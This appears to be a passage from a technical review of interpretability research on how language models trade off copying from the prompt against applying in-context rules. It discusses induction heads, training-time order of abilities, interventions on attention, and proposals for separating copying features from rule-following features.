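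Training strengthens some kinds of copying more than others. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models a string of characters and asked for the one just after, or just before, a given character. Their theoretical analysis predicts that the two directions should be equally hard for transformers, but every model was better at retrieving the character after. When the models had to copy whole strings, removing one set of heads destroyed forward copying and left backward copying almost intact, and removing another set did the reverse. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each task largely closed the gap. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the original bias to pretraining. Predicting natural text requires continuing a phrase far more often than reversing it.

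### A prompt on which copying gives the wrong answer

In the tests so far, each task has one right answer and the researcher can't tell how a model reached it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a prompt on which copying the nearest example and applying the rule give different answers. It describes a made-up language:

| Words in the prompt | Form |
|---|---|
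| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The first four lines define an ending for each of "small", "big", "one" and "many". The next three combine these endings. Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak" as the missing form, while reusing the endings from the nearest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new endings, so a model can't learn them in advance.

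Once a model has written "wug-or-", a simple induction head would attend to the "um" that followed an earlier "or-", and so favour the copied answer. A model that follows the rule has to take "nak" from elsewhere in the prompt. The two answers take their last ending from different places, but a model could use the same copying mechanism for both.

The researchers compare the probabilities of the copied form, $p_c$, and the rule-based form, $p_r$:

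$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

Of 17 models, six gave the copied form at least 70 per cent of this combined probability, eight gave it at most 30 per cent, and three were in between. The table gives percentages for some of these models. A model "ranks the rule first" if it gives the rule-based form a higher probability than each of the three other combinations of endings, so chance is 25 per cent.

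| Model | P(copy) | Ranks the rule first | Writes the rule-based form | Writes the copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 | 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 | 0 |

Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest Pythia model copies while a Qwen model a seventh of its size follows the rule. The same Pythia model continues ten-word random strings almost perfectly, so a model can copy very well without following rules.

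To find out what controls the choice, Yang and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to particular words. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was normally about eight times as likely as the rule-based one. Blocking attention to the misleading ending in the nearest example ("um" in the table) made the rule-based form about 13 times as likely as the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, the rule-based form was normally thousands of times as likely as the copied one. Blocking attention to the requested value, the word "many" in the last line, made the copied form about four times as likely as the rule-based one.

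However, the Pythia models can use the request to find a combination shown in the prompt, though they can rarely assemble one from its parts. The researchers replaced the activation at the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. When the prompt already showed the combination now required, the Pythia models tested wrote the correct new form in 59 to 69 per cent of cases. When it didn't, they wrote it in at most 8 per cent, compared with 26 to 91 per cent for the rule-following models tested.

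### The order of events in training

The fully trained OLMo-2 7B tends to follow the rule, and its developers released many intermediate versions. Yang and colleagues ran their test on these versions and estimated when each ability passed a fixed threshold.

| Event in OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word ("wug") reliably | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
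| Writes combinations that the prompt shows | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more control than the nearest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination without a choice of answers | 3.6 trillion |

A word's control is how much hiding it changes the model's preference between the two answers. Control shifts to the requested value at least 800 billion training tokens before accuracy passes chance. During that period the model still mostly answers wrongly, although its preference already depends on the right word.

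The later dates depend on low thresholds. A version of the model counts as writing the missing combination if it does so on at least 15 per cent of prompts, and the last version in this series did so on only 17 per cent. On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy rose above chance at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion, but control shifted in the same interval as before.

The order is also less general than one detailed timeline suggests. The researchers followed 17 training runs, of which seven ended above chance. In all seven, control first shifted to the requested value no later than the first saved version with above-chance accuracy, and none of the other ten runs made a lasting switch. But only three runs, including the one in the timeline, met all the criteria for a clean sequence. In an older OLMo model, control wavered until well after accuracy had risen. When the prompts used short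 codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2 7B passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, around the time control shifted. When the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, accuracy passed chance within 20 steps, no later than control shifted. A model can therefore acquire the ability without the long intermediate stage.

All the Pythia models stopped training at 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2 7B needed to switch its preference. Longer training might have changed their preference too, but it isn't enough by itself, since one model in the study still favoured the copy after five trillion tokens.

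### Suppressing copying and practising the rule

A model may have learned a rule but still copy because its copying heads override the rule. If so, weakening those heads should make it follow the rule more often. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia 2.8B with the same heads' outputs on other prompts. Given the correct start of the form, the model then chose the right next ending 49 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent. But it wrote the whole missing form on only 11 per cent of prompts, up from 5 per cent, and got worse at writing combinations that were in the prompt.

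They also tried this during training, penalising a small model, SmolLM2-360M, for a billion tokens whenever the ten heads that most favoured the copied form attended to the misleading ending. Attention to that ending fell from about a third to under 1 per cent. The copied form still had slightly more than half of the combined probability, and the model never wrote the right form. Other heads could have taken over the copying, as in the Hapax team's attempts, but if the model had a hidden ability to apply the rule, it should have written the right form at least occasionally.

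Training on similar tasks worked far better. The researchers continued training a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and replaced 3 per cent of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. The documents used different words, endings and templates from the test. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from the synthetic documents, P(copy) had fallen from 82 per cent to nearly zero. After a billion tokens, the model wrote the missing form on 99 per cent of prompts, compared with 1 per cent for a model trained further on ordinary text. Training on passages from real documents that define a term and later use it made no difference.

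The model doesn't seem to have lost its ordinary copying ability in exchange. It predicts general text about as well as before, and repeated pairs make up nearly a third of such text, so a serious loss of copying should have made its predictions noticeably worse. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't test the model on random strings.

In a variant of the experiment, the smaller model was trained on documents in which every requested combination also appeared on another word. The model could have answered these requests by copying from the correct line, yet it learned to write missing combinations nearly as well, on 65 and 77 per cent of prompts in two runs, compared with 71 and 84 per cent without this restriction. With both kinds of document, the model does better if it uses the whole request to decide which endings to fetch. This supports the idea that the copying model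 mainly lacked a way to direct its lookups.

The new skill carried over to versions of the test with codes and with Quechua nouns, but brought no general improvement on other tasks that require combining rules. The researchers also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises in which a passage assigns a meaning to a label and a question depends on it. When they replaced the class names in three standard datasets with invented symbols, accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the original passages. Performance on made-up endings did not change. Looking up an assigned label and combining two endings both involve following a rule in the prompt, but a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

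### Changes inside the model

Training also changes how a model's final activation encodes the answer. Niu and colleagues split the matrix that turns this activation $h$ into logits into perpendicular directions, 5,120 of them in the largest Pythia model. The logit of token $t$ is then a sum over directions,

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i u_{t,i}\, s_i\, (v_i \cdot h),$$

where $v_i$ is a direction, $s_i$ its overall strength and $u_{t,i}$ its connection to token $t$. They counted the directions that gave the answer a score above 0.2. The number rose until about step 20,000 of 143,000, then declined and levelled off above zero. It followed the same course for all six of their tasks, although copying appeared suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000 and translation improved gradually over most of the training.

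Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to use a common subspace across tasks, which would support the idea of shared machinery. But they measure the last layer, where the model has already found the answer, and tasks that find it in different ways could still share the final step. The formula in their paper also includes only $v_i \cdot h$. If their code does the same, the count doesn't depend on the answer. It would show how many directions the final activation uses, and that number could easily change in the same way during training for every task.

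Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, ask when a model starts to follow chains of references, such as the code "a = 42; b = a". To find the value of b, a head could attend to a, which is a reference, or directly to 42. They predict that models learn the step to the reference first, and they explain why either step may take a long time to learn. If $A$ is the attention weight on the right token and $s$ its attention score, then

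$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\right).$$

The training signal for attending to a token is proportional to the attention that token already receives. Early in training, a head may attend almost entirely to punctuation or other frequent symbols. If such a symbol's attention score is 5 higher than the right token's, the right token gets less than 1 per cent of the attention, and the head learns to attend to it very slowly. Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code, and it learned to link variables sooner when they blocked the training signal from these symbols.

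They plotted attention in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, at training steps 1,000, 20,000 and 143,000. In English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", each item already attended to the one before it at step 1,000, and attention to the first item had also grown by the end of training. In code, the pattern appeared later and was weaker.

This is consistent with their prediction but doesn't establish it. In a regular chain, the previous item is always about the same distance away, so a head that attends a fixed number of tokens back would produce the same result. Three checkpoints also give only a rough estimate of the timing, and Zhao and Du didn't intervene on these heads to check whether the model uses them to answer. Testing chains with irregular gaps, together with the transplant tests used for binding, would show when real references appear.

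### Selecting features when methods disagree

The rule-completion prompts that Hoang and colleagues use don't separate copying from rule following, because both give the right answer. If a model switches between the two, the 90 per cent threshold may exclude the features of both. Suppose a model copies on 60 per cent of the prompts, applies the rule on the rest, and is always right. A feature that helps only with copying is active on 60 per cent of correct answers, and one that helps only with the rule is active on 40 per cent, so both fail. A feature that marks the colon before the answer is active on every correct answer and passes.

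Prompts for which copying and following the schema give different answers would avoid this, and they don't require invented grammar. A translation prompt could begin with "apple → pomme", continue with several German examples such as "chair → Stuhl", and end with "apple →". Copying gives "pomme", while following the schema gives "Apfel". Researchers could sort the prompts by the model's answer and apply the activity test to each group separately. Features that pass only in the "pomme" group would be candidates for copying, and those that pass only in the "Apfel" group for following the schema.

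Removing a feature should then shift the balance between the two answers in a predictable direction. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest measuring this balance as a log ratio of the answers' probabilities rather than checking only whether the top answer changes, since the probabilities can shift long before accuracy does.
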